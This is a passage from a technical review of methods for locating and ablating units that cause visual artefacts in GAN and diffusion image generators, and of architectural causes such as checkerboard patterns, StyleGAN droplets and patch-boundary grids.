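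Each unit's own mask A consists of the top 0.5% of its activations over all pictures, or slightly more than one of the 256 cells per picture on average. The unit's defective score is its mean IoU with the defect mask over the set X of artefact pictures:

DS(u) = (1/|X|) Σ |A_u(x) ∩ M(x)| / |A_u(x) ∪ M(x)|, summed over the pictures x in X

Bau and colleagues averaged the areas over all pictures before dividing. The method here divides the areas for each picture before averaging, so a small stain in one picture counts as much as a large one in another.

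The masks depend on what the classifier has learned. If many of the faces labelled "artefact" also wear glasses, the heatmap may highlight the glasses, and units that draw glasses then get a high defective score. Tousi and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, because some of their corrected faces lost glasses or sunglasses even though the fault was in the background.

### Weakening units in several layers

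Switching off the 20 units with the highest defective scores in layer 6 removed some artefacts, such as a shadow across a church. It did not repair a hole in a wall or a fault in the texture of another picture. The texture fault persisted because many units in the layer contribute to it, and the top 20 didn't include them all. Tousi and colleagues removed it by switching off 15 related units that they chose by hand.

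A longer list would include more of these units, but removing them all also damages the images more. In one church picture, removing more units shrinks a stain in the corner but degrades the trees and the building. The FID rises steeply with the number of units removed.

Their answer is sequential correction, which spreads a milder change over layers 1 to 6. In each layer, they take the 20% of units with the highest defective scores and replace each activation a with

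λ(1 − D)a

where D is the unit's defective score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A unit with D = 0.2 keeps 72% of its activation, one with D = 0.5 keeps 45%, and one with D = 1 goes to zero. The next layer then computes its activations from the weakened ones, and its own worst units get the same treatment. This changes about 600 units in all, most of them only partly.

The table gives FIDs for 1,000 artefact pictures from each of three Progressive GANs, before and after each kind of correction. The last row gives FIDs for 1,000 normal pictures for comparison.

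| Pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact pictures, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective score off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, unchanged | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Sequential correction has the best score in every column. It closes 94% of the gap between artefact and normal pictures for churches, 64% for bedrooms and only 23% for faces. Choosing units by their FID makes faces worse, raising the score from 36.16 to 44.37, which is worse than switching off random units. The method that worked on bedrooms in the first experiment therefore doesn't work on every generator.

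These FIDs come from small samples. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that an FID computed from N pictures is too high by roughly K/N, where K differs from one generator to another. Two GANs of identical design swapped ranks as N changed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that the error can grow with the square of the number of values the classifier produces per picture, usually 2,048. The small samples probably explain much of why even the normal faces score 29.80 here, while Karras and colleagues reported 7.30 for the same kind of generator. A correction that makes pictures more alike may also change K, so small differences between rows, such as 36.16 against 34.71 for faces, mean little.

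Human ratings were more even across the generators. Raters looked at 500 corrected pictures from each generator and judged 54.5% of the churches, 53.0% of the faces and 46.8% of the bedrooms to be free of artefacts. They saw at least some improvement in 86% of the churches and about 96% of the faces and bedrooms. The faces did about as well as the churches, although their FID hardly changed. But Tousi and colleagues don't report how many unaltered artefact pictures the raters would have judged normal. They would probably have passed some, because the labels depend on judgement.

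The method lowered the FID only slightly for newer generators. StyleGAN2, a successor to the Progressive GAN, uses a different set of convolution weights for each picture, which makes it hard to make one list of bad units. Tousi and colleagues therefore scored the units separately for each picture, using the classifier they had trained on Progressive GAN faces. The FID of 100 defective StyleGAN2 faces fell from 117.91 to 113.08, and that of 100 faces from another design, U-net GAN, fell from 145.15 to 143.85. A hundred pictures can vary in at most 99 of the 2,048 directions that the FID compares, so these scores would be high even for flawless faces and are poor evidence of either success or failure.

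### Activations that few inputs produce

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, find artefacts without labels, a classifier or photographs. They study neurons, each defined as a single unit at a single position.

One of their examples is a face with an unnatural red patch in the background. A neuron in the red patch and a neuron in the well-drawn mouth are both active. When the researchers vary the random input, the mouth neuron stays active over a wide range, but the red-patch neuron is active only near the original input. They call the red-patch neuron's pattern local activation.

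To measure it, they start from a picture's random input and change one of its numbers at a time. Let a₀ be the neuron's activation at the start. Moving up, they find the distance p₊ at which the activation first reaches zero, and moving down, the distance p₋, which is negative. If the activation never reaches zero, they stop at 30 or −30. With a₊ and a₋ as the activations at the two stopping points, the slopes on either side are

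s₊ = (a₊ − a₀)/p₊ and s₋ = (a₋ − a₀)/p₋

and the curvature is

C = (s₊ − s₋)/(p₊ − p₋)

C is the coefficient of x² in the parabola through the three points. The neuron's curvature score is the average of C over all the numbers in the input. For example, if an activation of 4 falls to zero at distances 2 and −2, the slopes are −2 and 2, and C is −4/4 = −1. If it falls to zero only at 20 and −20, C is −0.4/40 = −0.01. The narrower peak therefore has a curvature 100 times as large.

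The height of the activation also matters. If the activation in the first case were 8 instead of 4, C would be −2. A large score can come from an unusually strong activation as well as from a narrow one, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Jeong and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why artefacts would go with narrow peaks. If a neuron's activation makes pictures look less real to the discriminator, each training step on such a picture adjusts the generator's weights to reduce that activation. Over many steps, the range of inputs that activate the neuron also shrinks. If training stops before the range has vanished, a few inputs still activate the neuron and produce a defect. The derivation treats both networks as linear around a single input and follows a single update, and the researchers say the theoretical reasons remain an open question.

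To find defective pictures, the method scores each picture by adding up the sizes of the curvatures at the neurons in layer4 where the activation peaks. The experiment scored 10,000 random pictures per generator and compared the 1,000 with the highest scores to the 1,000 with the lowest. Scoring is slow. With one graphics card, each picture took 5.6 seconds for the Progressive GAN and 26.4 seconds for StyleGAN2, so 10,000 StyleGAN2 pictures would take about three days.

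They judged the pictures by their realism score, a measure from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019). The measure uses values from a classifier to represent each picture as a point, and draws a sphere around each real photograph that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Dividing each sphere's radius by the generated picture's distance from its centre gives one ratio per photograph, and the score is the largest of these ratios. A picture 8 units from a photograph whose sphere has radius 10 scores at least 1.25. A score of 1 or more means the picture lies inside at least one sphere.

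| Generator | Random pictures | Lowest curvature | Highest curvature | Highest, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 1.028 | 1.042 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 1.036 | 1.059 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 1.076 | 1.132 | 1.011 | 1.018 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 1.066 | 1.084 | 1.044 | 1.061 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | 1.048 | 1.071 | 1.027 | 1.047 |
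| StyleGAN2, horses | 1.056 | 1.046 | 1.053 | 1.054 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1.075 | 1.077 | 1.069 | 1.097 |

Detection works for six of the seven generators, where high-curvature pictures are less realistic than random ones and low-curvature pictures are more realistic. It fails for the horse generator, where low-curvature pictures have the lowest realism score. Jeong and colleagues also report that, in all seven generators, high-curvature pictures change more when the input moves by a tiny step. But this is close to what the curvature score already measures, so it adds less support than the realism scores do.

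As a separate test of correction, Jeong and colleagues ranked units by the average curvature of their neurons and weakened 100 units per layer up to layer4, in the same way as Tousi and colleagues. The Progressive GAN's realism score fell from 1.017 to 1.002 for bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. Realism rose slightly for its faces and for all four StyleGAN2 generators, though by only 0.001 for horses. The researchers suggest that the artefacts in bedrooms and churches are too severe for simple ablation to repair.

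They don't report results for correction with random units, so it isn't clear how much of the gain on StyleGAN2 depends on the choice of units. The corrected StyleGAN2 faces also give a reason to be cautious about the measure. They score 1.097, higher than the 1.075 for random faces from the same generator, although they were among its worst before correction. Removing defects should only bring bad pictures up to the ordinary level, so the higher score suggests that the correction also made the faces more typical.

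### Activations that occur in few pictures

Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, use a measure that takes much less computation. They too define a neuron as one unit at one position, and they call it activated when its value is above zero. A neuron's activation rate is the share of random inputs that activate it, estimated from 30,000 samples. Neurons with a rate of at most R are low-rate neurons, or LR-neurons, and the rest are high-rate neurons. They choose R = 0.3, so an LR-neuron can be active in up to 30% of pictures.

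To detect bad pictures, they generated 50,000 pictures from each of six generators and counted the active LR-neurons in three early layers, whose grids ranged from 4×4 to 16×16. They then compared the 2,000 pictures with the most active LR-neurons to the 2,000 with the fewest. Precision, the share of generated pictures that fall inside the region of real ones, was 0.83 to 0.92 for the pictures with few active LR-neurons and 0.42 to 0.76 for those with many. Recall, which measures variety, is the share of real photographs that fall inside the region of generated pictures. It was higher for the pictures with many active LR-neurons for all six generators. For StyleGAN2 faces, it was 0.22 for the pictures with few and 0.48 for those with many.

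Choi and colleagues infer that rarely active neurons serve to produce variety, and that artefacts appear when this fails. To test the role of these neurons, they set every active LR-neuron in each chosen layer to zero, computed the next layer from the result, and repeated the step there. This ablation can zero a unit at one position and leave it active at all the others, unlike in the experiments of Bau and colleagues.

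Of 10,000 StyleGAN2 faces labelled by hand, 1,300 had artefacts. Without ablation, these 1,300 have an FID of 48.9. The table shows their FID after ablation for different choices of neurons and layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layers 0, 1 | Layers 0, 1, 3 | Layers 0, 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate up to 0.1 | 48.7 | 46.9 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| Rate up to 0.3 | 44.9 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
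| Rate up to 0.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| Rate up to 0.7 | 240.8 | 241.2 | 259.0 | 233.3 | 277.7 | 342.5 |
| Rate above 0.7 | 74.1 | 124.1 | 118.6 | 147.2 | 155.1 | 163.0 |
| 30% of active neurons, chosen at random | 43.5 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 52.4 | 178.0 | 226.7 |

The best result, 29.6, comes from removing neurons with rates up to 0.3 in layers 0, 1 and 3. Removing them from layer 3 alone gives 31.9, which is most of the improvement. Finding LR-neurons requires no labels, but Choi and colleagues chose the best setting from 24 combinations by its score on the hand-labelled faces.

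Removing random neurons as a control also lowers the FID modestly in layers 0 and 1. In layer 0, the resulting FID of 43.5 is better than the 44.9 from removing LR-neurons, while in layer 1 random removal helps less than removing LR-neurons does. In layers 0, 1 and 3 together, random removal gives a far worse FID, 178.0 against 29.6 for removing LR-neurons. However, random removal always takes 30% of the active neurons, while the number of active LR-neurons varies from picture to picture and may be much smaller. A fairer control would remove the same number of neurons, with similar activations.

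The table also gives some reason to doubt that the most frequently active neurons are the most essential. In layer 0, raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the FID from 36.3 to 240.8, while removing every neuron above 0.7 gives an FID of only 74.1. The neurons active in 50% to 70% of pictures seem to matter most, perhaps simply because there are many of them.

### What disappears along with the artefacts

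Most of these methods can repair a picture only by removing or weakening something, and in every experiment this starts to do harm past a certain point. When Choi and colleagues added layer 5 to their best setting, the FID rose from 29.6 to 39.2. In one of their examples, ablation in the later layers removed most of the background and changed the hairstyle. Tousi and colleagues found that the FID of their faces rose sharply if sequential correction continued to layer 9 or 12. Even at their preferred setting, repairing the door of one church also changed the building's structure, and one face turned to a different angle.

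In independent work, *An Interactive Tuning Method for Generator Networks Trained by GAN* (Zhou and Yamaguchi, 2022) lets a user mark the faulty region of a picture, and the method ranks units by their activation in that region. The user then switches units off until the picture looks right, usually within five minutes. Switching off one unit removed a stain from a wall in a Progressive GAN bedroom. Removing a strange pattern from a bedcover in StyleGAN2 meant switching off 20 units in four layers, which also changed the bedcover's colour and wrinkles.

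In another bedroom image, removing an unwanted object also removed a bedside table. To prevent this, Zhou and Yamaguchi let the user mark a second region to preserve, and subtract each unit's relevance to that region from its relevance to the fault. Tousi and colleagues instead weaken activations only inside each image's defect mask. Both methods limit the damage in a single image, but a person or a classifier must first locate the fault.

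The loss of unusual content is harder to notice because it can improve the scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observed that StyleGAN faces with low realism scores often contain hats, microphones or objects in front of the face. They suspect that the generator draws such things badly. But the score is also biased against rare content. Photographs of unusual scenes have few close neighbours and therefore large spheres, and the calculation leaves out the larger half of the spheres to avoid errors. A well-drawn face with a microphone may get a low score because the photographs most like it were left out.

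Choi and colleagues built a similar preference into their labels. They counted a face as an artefact if it was distorted or contained "weird objects" resembling a hat, a hand or a microphone. Some of these objects are surely malformed, but ablation that removed every microphone, well-formed or not, would also score well on these labels.

In the same year, Jaesik Choi's group treated such objects as a strength. In *Rarity Score*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) rank generated pictures by how uncommon they are and credit StyleGAN2 with faces that have crowns, microphones and hair bands. A picture's rarity is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains it and is centred on a real photograph. A picture outside all the spheres gets no score, because it may be broken. The artefact experiments do not distinguish rare pictures from broken ones in this way. Ablation would be removing defects if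 it moved broken pictures into the spheres and left the rarity of the others unchanged, but it would be removing variety if it lowered the rarity of pictures that were already inside.

### Where the three methods agree and conflict

The methods from Jaesik Choi's group agree most on detection. Activations in early layers, where the grid is at most 16×16, carry information about whether the finished picture will look wrong. Jeong and colleagues showed this for six of seven generators, and Choi and colleagues for all six of theirs, without using labels to rank the pictures.

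The evidence on repair is less consistent. Tousi and colleagues improved FID most on the Progressive GAN's church and bedroom generators, while Jeong and colleagues made pictures from the same two generators less realistic. The defective score may be better than the curvature score for choosing units in these generators. But the two experiments also used different measures and sets of bad pictures, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

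For StyleGAN2 faces, the FID fell by 4% in the experiment of Tousi and colleagues and by 39% in that of Choi and colleagues. The first figure is based on 100 pictures and a classifier trained for another generator. Part of the second may come from the removal of hats and microphones. Neither is a reliable estimate of how many defects ablation can repair in that network.

It is also unclear whether rarity distinguishes harmful activations from harmless ones. In layers 0, 1 and 3, removing the neurons with activation rates up to 0.1 lowers the FID by 8.6 points, less than half of the 19.3 points from removing all those with rates up to 0.3. Much of the gain therefore comes from neurons that are active in 10% to 30% of pictures. Those pictures must include many normal ones, since only 13% of the labelled faces had artefacts.

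None of the three experiments measured how much correction changes normal pictures. Tousi and colleagues show examples of good pictures that stay nearly the same, but give no FID for normal pictures after correction. The three papers also don't report whether their scores identify the same units. All three groups used the Progressive GAN trained on celebrity faces, so they could compare their lists of units without training a new generator.

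## Do artefacts come from particular units or from the design of the network?

The methods described so far all produce a list of units or neurons to switch off. Such a list is possible for almost any artefact, because everything in a picture passes through units before it reaches the pixels, so the list doesn't show that those units are the underlying cause. Engineers choose the architecture, the sequence of operations that the layers perform, before training starts, and training only sets the weights. If the architecture makes a flaw hard to avoid, training will produce units that carry it, and a second training run will probably produce different units with the same flaw.

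### A checkerboard from uneven overlap

Many generators of the mid-2010s left a faint checkerboard pattern on their pictures, most visible in strong colours. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the pattern to deconvolution, the operation these networks used to enlarge a grid of values. A deconvolution layer multiplies each value in the small grid by a short list of weights, called the kernel, and adds the results to a window of the large grid. The stride is the distance between one window and the next.

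Take a single row of values, a kernel of size 3 with weights a, b and c, and a stride of 2. The windows are three cells wide but start only two cells apart, so neighbouring windows share a cell:

| Output cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first input | a | b | c | | | | |
| From the second input | | | a | b | c | | |
| From the third input | | | | | a | b | c |
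| Total if all inputs and weights are 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The input is flat, but the output alternates between 1 and 2 away from the ends. In an image, both the rows and the columns alternate, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others.

Training could cancel the pattern by finding weights with b = a + c, such as ½, 1 and ½. But a layer has a separate kernel for every pair of input and output units, and all of them must meet this condition for flat areas to stay flat whatever the activations. Odena and colleagues observe that networks rarely learn such weights. A kernel of size 4 removes the uneven overlap, since every cell away from the ends then receives two contributions. But the totals, a + c and b + d, need not be equal, so such networks still show milder checkerboards.

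Enlarging the grid first and convolving afterwards avoids uneven overlap. Copying each value turns 1, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and a convolution with stride 1 and weights a, b and c then gives a + b + c in every cell away from the ends, so flat areas stay flat whatever the weights are. The Progressive GAN enlarges its grids this way, so uneven overlap can't explain the artefacts that Bau and colleagues found in its images of bedrooms.

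Odena and colleagues tested the explanation by swapping layers in a GAN. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. With deconvolution only in the last layer, the four-pixel pattern disappeared. Both patterns disappeared when no layer used deconvolution. The patterns were present before training, when the weights were random and no unit had learned anything.

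They also found that the cause can lie outside the generator. If the generator's design neither promotes nor suppresses checkerboards, a discriminator whose first layer has a stride of 2 can produce them, because its training signal reaches some pixels much more strongly than their neighbours. Examining only the finished generator would not reveal this cause.

Ablation could easily make particular units look responsible for a checkerboard pattern even when the deconvolution produces it. A layer adds a learned constant to its output, which is enough to produce an average colour. The further a colour is from the average, the more the deconvolution has to contribute, and the stronger the checkerboard gets. Switching off the units behind a bright red patch would therefore weaken the pattern by fading the red.

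### The droplets in StyleGAN

Most pictures generated by the first StyleGAN contain blobs that resemble water droplets. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* that a droplet is usually present in the generator's featuremaps even when the finished picture doesn't show one. It starts at a resolution of about 64×64, affects every featuremap from there on, and grows stronger towards the output. This is odd, because the discriminator should detect such a regular flaw and training should remove it.

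They blame a normalisation step that, for each unit and each picture, subtracts the featuremap's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This makes every featuremap equally strong, which erases any information in their relative strengths. They hypothesise that the generator compensates by producing a spike, a very high value in one small area. The spike dominates the standard deviation, so its height determines how much the division shrinks the rest of the featuremap.

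Normalisation doesn't change a 64×64 featuremap whose 4,096 values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one cell is set to 640, the variance rises to about 1 + 640²/4,096 = 101 and the standard deviation to about 10, so normalisation shrinks the other values to about a tenth of their size. A spike of 64 would shrink them to about 71%. The size of the spike therefore controls the scale of the rest of the featuremap, but the spike also creates a blob in one place.

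When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation step, the droplets disappeared completely. Removing it also reduced control over the pictures, so they replaced the step in StyleGAN2. The new step uses the weights to calculate how strong a featuremap should be on average, then divides by that number instead of the featuremap's measured strength. A spike no longer changes the scale of anything else, and this also eliminates the droplets.

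The FID barely changed with the redesign, going from 4.40 to 4.39 for faces and from 3.27 to 3.04 for cars. The redesign also altered other details and gave up a little precision for recall, so a gain and a loss may partly cancel. Still, a flaw in nearly every picture made almost no difference to the score for faces, so anyone who uses the FID to look for artefact units could miss them.

The droplet is missing from perhaps one picture in a thousand, and those pictures are severely corrupted. Karras and colleagues follow one of them through the layers. At 64×64 its feature map resembles that of a good picture, but at 128×128 no droplet forms and the facial features come out of the normalisation too strong. At 256×256 the values overshoot, and several stray droplets appear at higher resolutions. They conclude that the generator "fully relies on" the droplet. This is a single case that arose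 by itself, not a controlled removal, so an earlier fault might have caused both the missing droplet and the damage. But the facial features did come out too strong, as the volume-control account predicts.

If the account is right, zeroing the droplet is the wrong fix. In the example above, deleting the spike before normalisation would make every other value in the featuremap ten times larger. Switching off a few units wouldn't work either, because the droplet is in all of them. The rarity methods from Jaesik Choi's group would probably miss the droplet too, because it appears in nearly every picture.

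The same paper describes a second artefact that may matter more for the Progressive GAN. When a generated face turns, its teeth can stay aligned with the camera instead of following the head. Karras and colleagues suspect that the staged training used for both generators causes this. Each resolution is the output resolution for a while, so its layers learn to produce the finest detail they can, and details then tend to stick to certain positions in the image.

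### Dots in the decoders of diffusion models

Diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the image need a decoder to turn the result into pixels. In *LiteVAE*, Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2024) noticed areas with excessively large values in the feature maps of such a decoder. Citing the StyleGAN analysis, they attributed these to normalisation, which they replaced with a step much like the one in StyleGAN2. The feature maps became more even and the reconstructions improved.

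Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (*VIVAT*, 2025) worked on a decoder that produced two faults near the edge of the picture, a blurred frame and a bright dot in the corner. They suspected that both came from zero padding, in which the convolutions treat everything beyond the edge as zeros. Padding with a mirror image of the picture removed the blur, but the dot now appeared all over the picture instead of in the corner. They traced the dot to activations that grow over several consecutive decoder layers, and removed it with a different kind of normalisation that also passes information between parts of the picture.

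One group removed dots by taking normalisation out and the other by adding more, so it is too simple to say that normalisation causes droplets in decoders. In both cases, a change of design worked without anyone singling out a unit. The evidence in *VIVAT* is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the dot appears.

Artefacts can start before the decoder. According to *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026), the compressed images of Stable Diffusion v1.5, unlike those of Stable Diffusion XL, already contain regions with outlying values, which the decoder can amplify into blobs.

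### Grid lines in diffusion transformers

The best-documented recent case is a faint grid in images made by diffusion transformers that work directly on pixels, without compressing the image first. A common design, the Just Image Transformer (JiT), cuts a 256×256 picture into 256 patches of 16×16 pixels and gives each patch one token. At the end, a single linear layer turns each token separately into the 768 colour values of its patch.

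Lukovnikov, Müller and Fischer (2026), in *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement*, argue that this last layer makes the grid more likely. Two neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch boundary come from different tokens, and no later operation compares them. The transformer therefore has to make the tokens consistent before this layer, so that every edge and texture continues across the boundary.

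Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed only the output layers and kept the rest of the network and the training setup fixed. The linear version produced a visible grid. A small convolutional network called DiP produced smoother boundaries and scored 0.755 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, compared with 0.738 for the linear version. Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to DiP's convolutions, which they say let neighbouring patches interact. Lukovnikov and colleagues, however, describe DiP as working inside one patch at a time, and if they are right, something else must explain the smoother boundaries.

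Wei, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PixelUMM*, measured the grid in generated videos. Their network produces frames in blocks of four, so seams can appear between blocks of frames as well as between patches. They compared the jump in colour at a boundary with the average difference between neighbouring pixels or frames, so a score of 1 means no visible seam on average. Over 72 prompts, the linear layer scored 1.078 at patch boundaries and 1.160 between blocks of frames. Replacing it with one of three convolutional versions and training further lowered both scores. The version that came closest to 1 also made blurrier videos, and its training loss stayed above 0.05, against about 0.02 for the other two. The three versions need 5.6 to 17.1 times as much computation as the linear layer.

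The design matters here, but so does the training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scene-Text Refinement via Pixel-Space Grouped Image Generation*, weakened the same grid without changing the architecture. JiT's training recipe almost never uses pictures with only a little noise. Lukovnikov and colleagues calculate that it samples the least noisy 5% of the range about 1.4 times in a million, whereas even sampling would do so one time in twenty. When Liu and colleagues continued training with even sampling, the jumps at patch boundaries shrank, both in their own model and in another one, MiniT2I.

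The two findings are compatible, much as they are for deconvolution. The linear layer makes a grid easy to produce, and the network has to learn to avoid it. It can learn little of this if training skips the stage at which fine detail appears.

*Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026), a weather-forecasting study, found a pattern that repeats every four pixels, aligned with the patches. Moving the patch grid by a random amount at each forecast step helped but didn't prevent the pattern. Estimating the pattern and subtracting it removed only part of it, because its strength varies from place to place. Repairing the finished network's output wasn't enough, so the researchers changed the decoder.

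One flaw in these models comes from the sampling code rather than the units or the architecture. JiT's code has a safeguard against dividing by very small numbers. As a side effect, the last of 50 steps goes only 40% of the way to the network's clean prediction and leaves some noise behind. Liu and colleagues found that correcting this step reduces speckle. But when Lukovnikov and colleagues removed the safeguard from the smaller JiT model, its FID worsened from 3.64 to 5.43. Adding faint random noise to the finished pictures brought it back to 3.81. The noisier pictures get better FID scores here, so anyone relying on FID would keep the flaw.

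### Unusually large tokens

The answer is less settled for tokens whose values grow far larger than the rest. (The related term "massive activations" refers to single channels, not whole tokens.) In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such tokens both in a diffusion transformer and in the image-recognition network whose output it works on. Leaving the largest 0.1% out of the training loss made the FID slightly worse, 6.06 instead of 5.89. Adding registers, spare tokens that belong to no part of the picture, improved it to 5.33. Registers in both networks brought it to 4.58, though registers in the recognition network alone gave 4.63. Wu and colleagues interpret the large tokens as a symptom of lost local information.

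Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found no noticeable outliers among the picture's own tokens in the models they studied most closely. Registers still helped, lowering the FID of a small pixel-based model from 7.39 to 5.30, and the registers themselves developed very large values. In models that work on the output of a recognition network, registers made the FID worse, raising it from 6.58 to 7.48, although Wu and colleagues report gains in such models. The large values may well do something useful, as the droplet seems to. But both groups mostly measured the FID, so the evidence linking these values to any particular visible artefact is much weaker than for the grid.

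### Telling a faulty unit from a faulty design

The most direct test is to train the same architecture again on the same photographs, from new random weights, and see whether the same kind of artefact comes back and how often. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so unit 231 in one run does not correspond to unit 231 in the next. An artefact caused by an accident of one training run should be absent or rarer in the others. If it returns in every run, even in different units, the cause is something the runs share. That could be the architecture, the training settings or the photographs, and only changing them one at a time can show which. In *VIVAT*, for instance, a grid appeared when the discriminator had too much weight in training, and lowering that weight reduced it.

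A test that needs less computation would start from the trained generator, hold the flagged units at zero, and continue training. If other units begin to draw the artefact, the flagged units produced it but were not its underlying cause. The dot in *VIVAT* is the closest case here, since it persisted after a change of padding but moved elsewhere.

Two quicker checks need no retraining but identify fewer faults. The first is to run the network with random weights. Any artefact already visible, like the checkerboard, must come from the design. An artefact that is absent may still come from the design, because the generator can learn to make it during training, as it does with droplets. The second check is to look at where the flaw appears. If it always falls on multiples of 16 pixels, or moves when the patch grid moves, it has more to do with the layout of the network than with any one unit.

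Bau and colleagues improved the generated bedroom pictures by switching off 20 units linked to artefacts, but this result fits both explanations. If a retrained bedroom generator produced about as many smears and warped walls, switching off its own worst units might improve its pictures just as much, but the cause of the artefacts would be something the two generators share.

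## Why do some objects resist removal?

Switching off 20 units removes about half of the tree pixels from church pictures, but other objects are much harder to remove. In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues used their causal search to find 20 units each for people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs in a conference-room generator. They switched off one set at a time in 1,000 random pictures and measured the share of that object's pixels that disappeared. This removed most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished.

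The researchers then searched for 20 window units in each of five generators, trained on conference rooms, churches, living rooms, kitchens and bedrooms. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms and harder to remove from the other scenes. Sometimes the windows only shrank or became fewer, and sometimes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, took their place. Bedroom windows were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs in conference rooms.

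Every set contained 20 units, so the differences don't come from switching off more units for some objects than for others. Comparing windows with windows also rules out the idea that some kinds of object are easy to remove in any generator. Size or shape could still have an effect, because windows differ between scenes.

### Has the generator learned a choice?

Bau and colleagues hypothesise that an object resists removal when the generator has learned only a low "level of choice" about it. Chairs help define a conference room, so a generator trained on such rooms has not learned to leave them out. They add that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, and that the generator seems to have learned this pattern.

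But the generator learns from photographs, and a photograph of a bedroom's inner wall shows no window even if the building code requires the room to have one. The hypothesis therefore depends on how many training photographs contain each object, which the paper doesn't report.

The paper doesn't define "level of choice" either. One natural measure is the entropy of whether the object is present. An object in half of the pictures has an entropy of 1 bit, and an object in 99% of them has 0.08 bits. On this measure, the hypothesis predicts that an object will be hard to remove if its entropy is low because it is nearly always present.

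One plausible explanation is how the network's later layers were trained. Some church photographs have trees and others don't, so during training the later layers often had to turn activations for a treeless church into a realistic picture. Switching off the tree units gives them similar activations. But if nearly every bedroom photograph shows a window, switching off the window units gives the later layers a combination of activations they rarely or never received in training, and there is no particular reason for the result to be a bedroom with a plain wall.

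The partial effect of removal also fits the hypothesis. Switching off the chair units makes the chairs fewer and smaller. The generator could have learned this kind of variation from the photographs, because conference rooms differ in how many chairs they have and how large the chairs look, but few have none.

Still, the evidence comes from five objects in one generator and one object in five generators, and the researchers proposed the hypothesis to explain those same results. Bau repeats the hypothesis word for word in the 2021 thesis.

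Another result in that thesis complicates measuring choice from the photographs. Bau found that a church generator's pictures contain far fewer people, cars and fences than its training photographs. The generator leaves these objects out altogether rather than drawing them badly. A generator can therefore produce many pictures without an object that is common in its training data, so a test of the hypothesis should count how often the object is missing from generated pictures as well as from photographs.

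### Are 20 units too few?

A simpler explanation is that more than 20 units draw the chairs. The number 20 is only a convention, and some objects match many more units. Sofas match 65 in one layer of the living-room generator.

An object can appear without a unit that usually goes with it, as an example from a kitchen generator shows. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues used unit 314, which matches parts of windows, to predict whether a picture contains a large window. They compared 800 generated pictures in which windows fill more than 5% of the area with 800 in which they don't. Predicting a large window whenever the unit's highest activation exceeds 8.03 is correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

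But many pictures with large windows don't activate the unit. The rule makes about 349 errors in 1,600 pictures. Even if every error were a missed window, the unit would still be active in about 56% of the large-window pictures. Bau and colleagues conclude that other units may draw windows too.

This is good evidence that windows don't depend on unit 314 alone. It is weaker evidence that they don't depend on a set of 20 units, because the other 19 might draw the windows that appear when unit 314 is inactive. The test also didn't switch any units off.

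The range of object parts that units match is another hint as to why some objects resist removal. Bau and colleagues chart the classes that layer4 units match in each generator, counting the top, bottom, left and right halves of an object as separate classes. The table lists these matches alongside the removal results.

| Object | Classes that layer4 units match | After switching off 20 units |
|---|---|---|
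| Conference room, curtains | None | Mostly gone |
| Conference room, windows | Whole window | Mostly gone |
| Conference room, people | Whole person, two halves, torso | Mostly gone |
| Conference room, tables | Whole table, all four halves | Smaller and sparser |
| Conference room, chairs | Chair, seat, swivel chair, six halves of these | Smaller and sparser |
| Bedroom, windows | Whole window, at least three halves | As hard to remove as conference-room tables and chairs |

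Objects whose parts have separate units tend to resist removal. This may be because some units produce the left side of a table and others its top, so turning off 20 units may leave others active that still produce part of the table. People are a partial exception, because they are easy to remove even though units match their halves and torsos.

Church windows are another exception. They are harder to remove than conference-room windows, although no layer4 unit matches half of a church window. Size may explain the lack of a match, because each layer4 cell covers 32×32 pixels and half of a small church window is too small for any unit there to match well.

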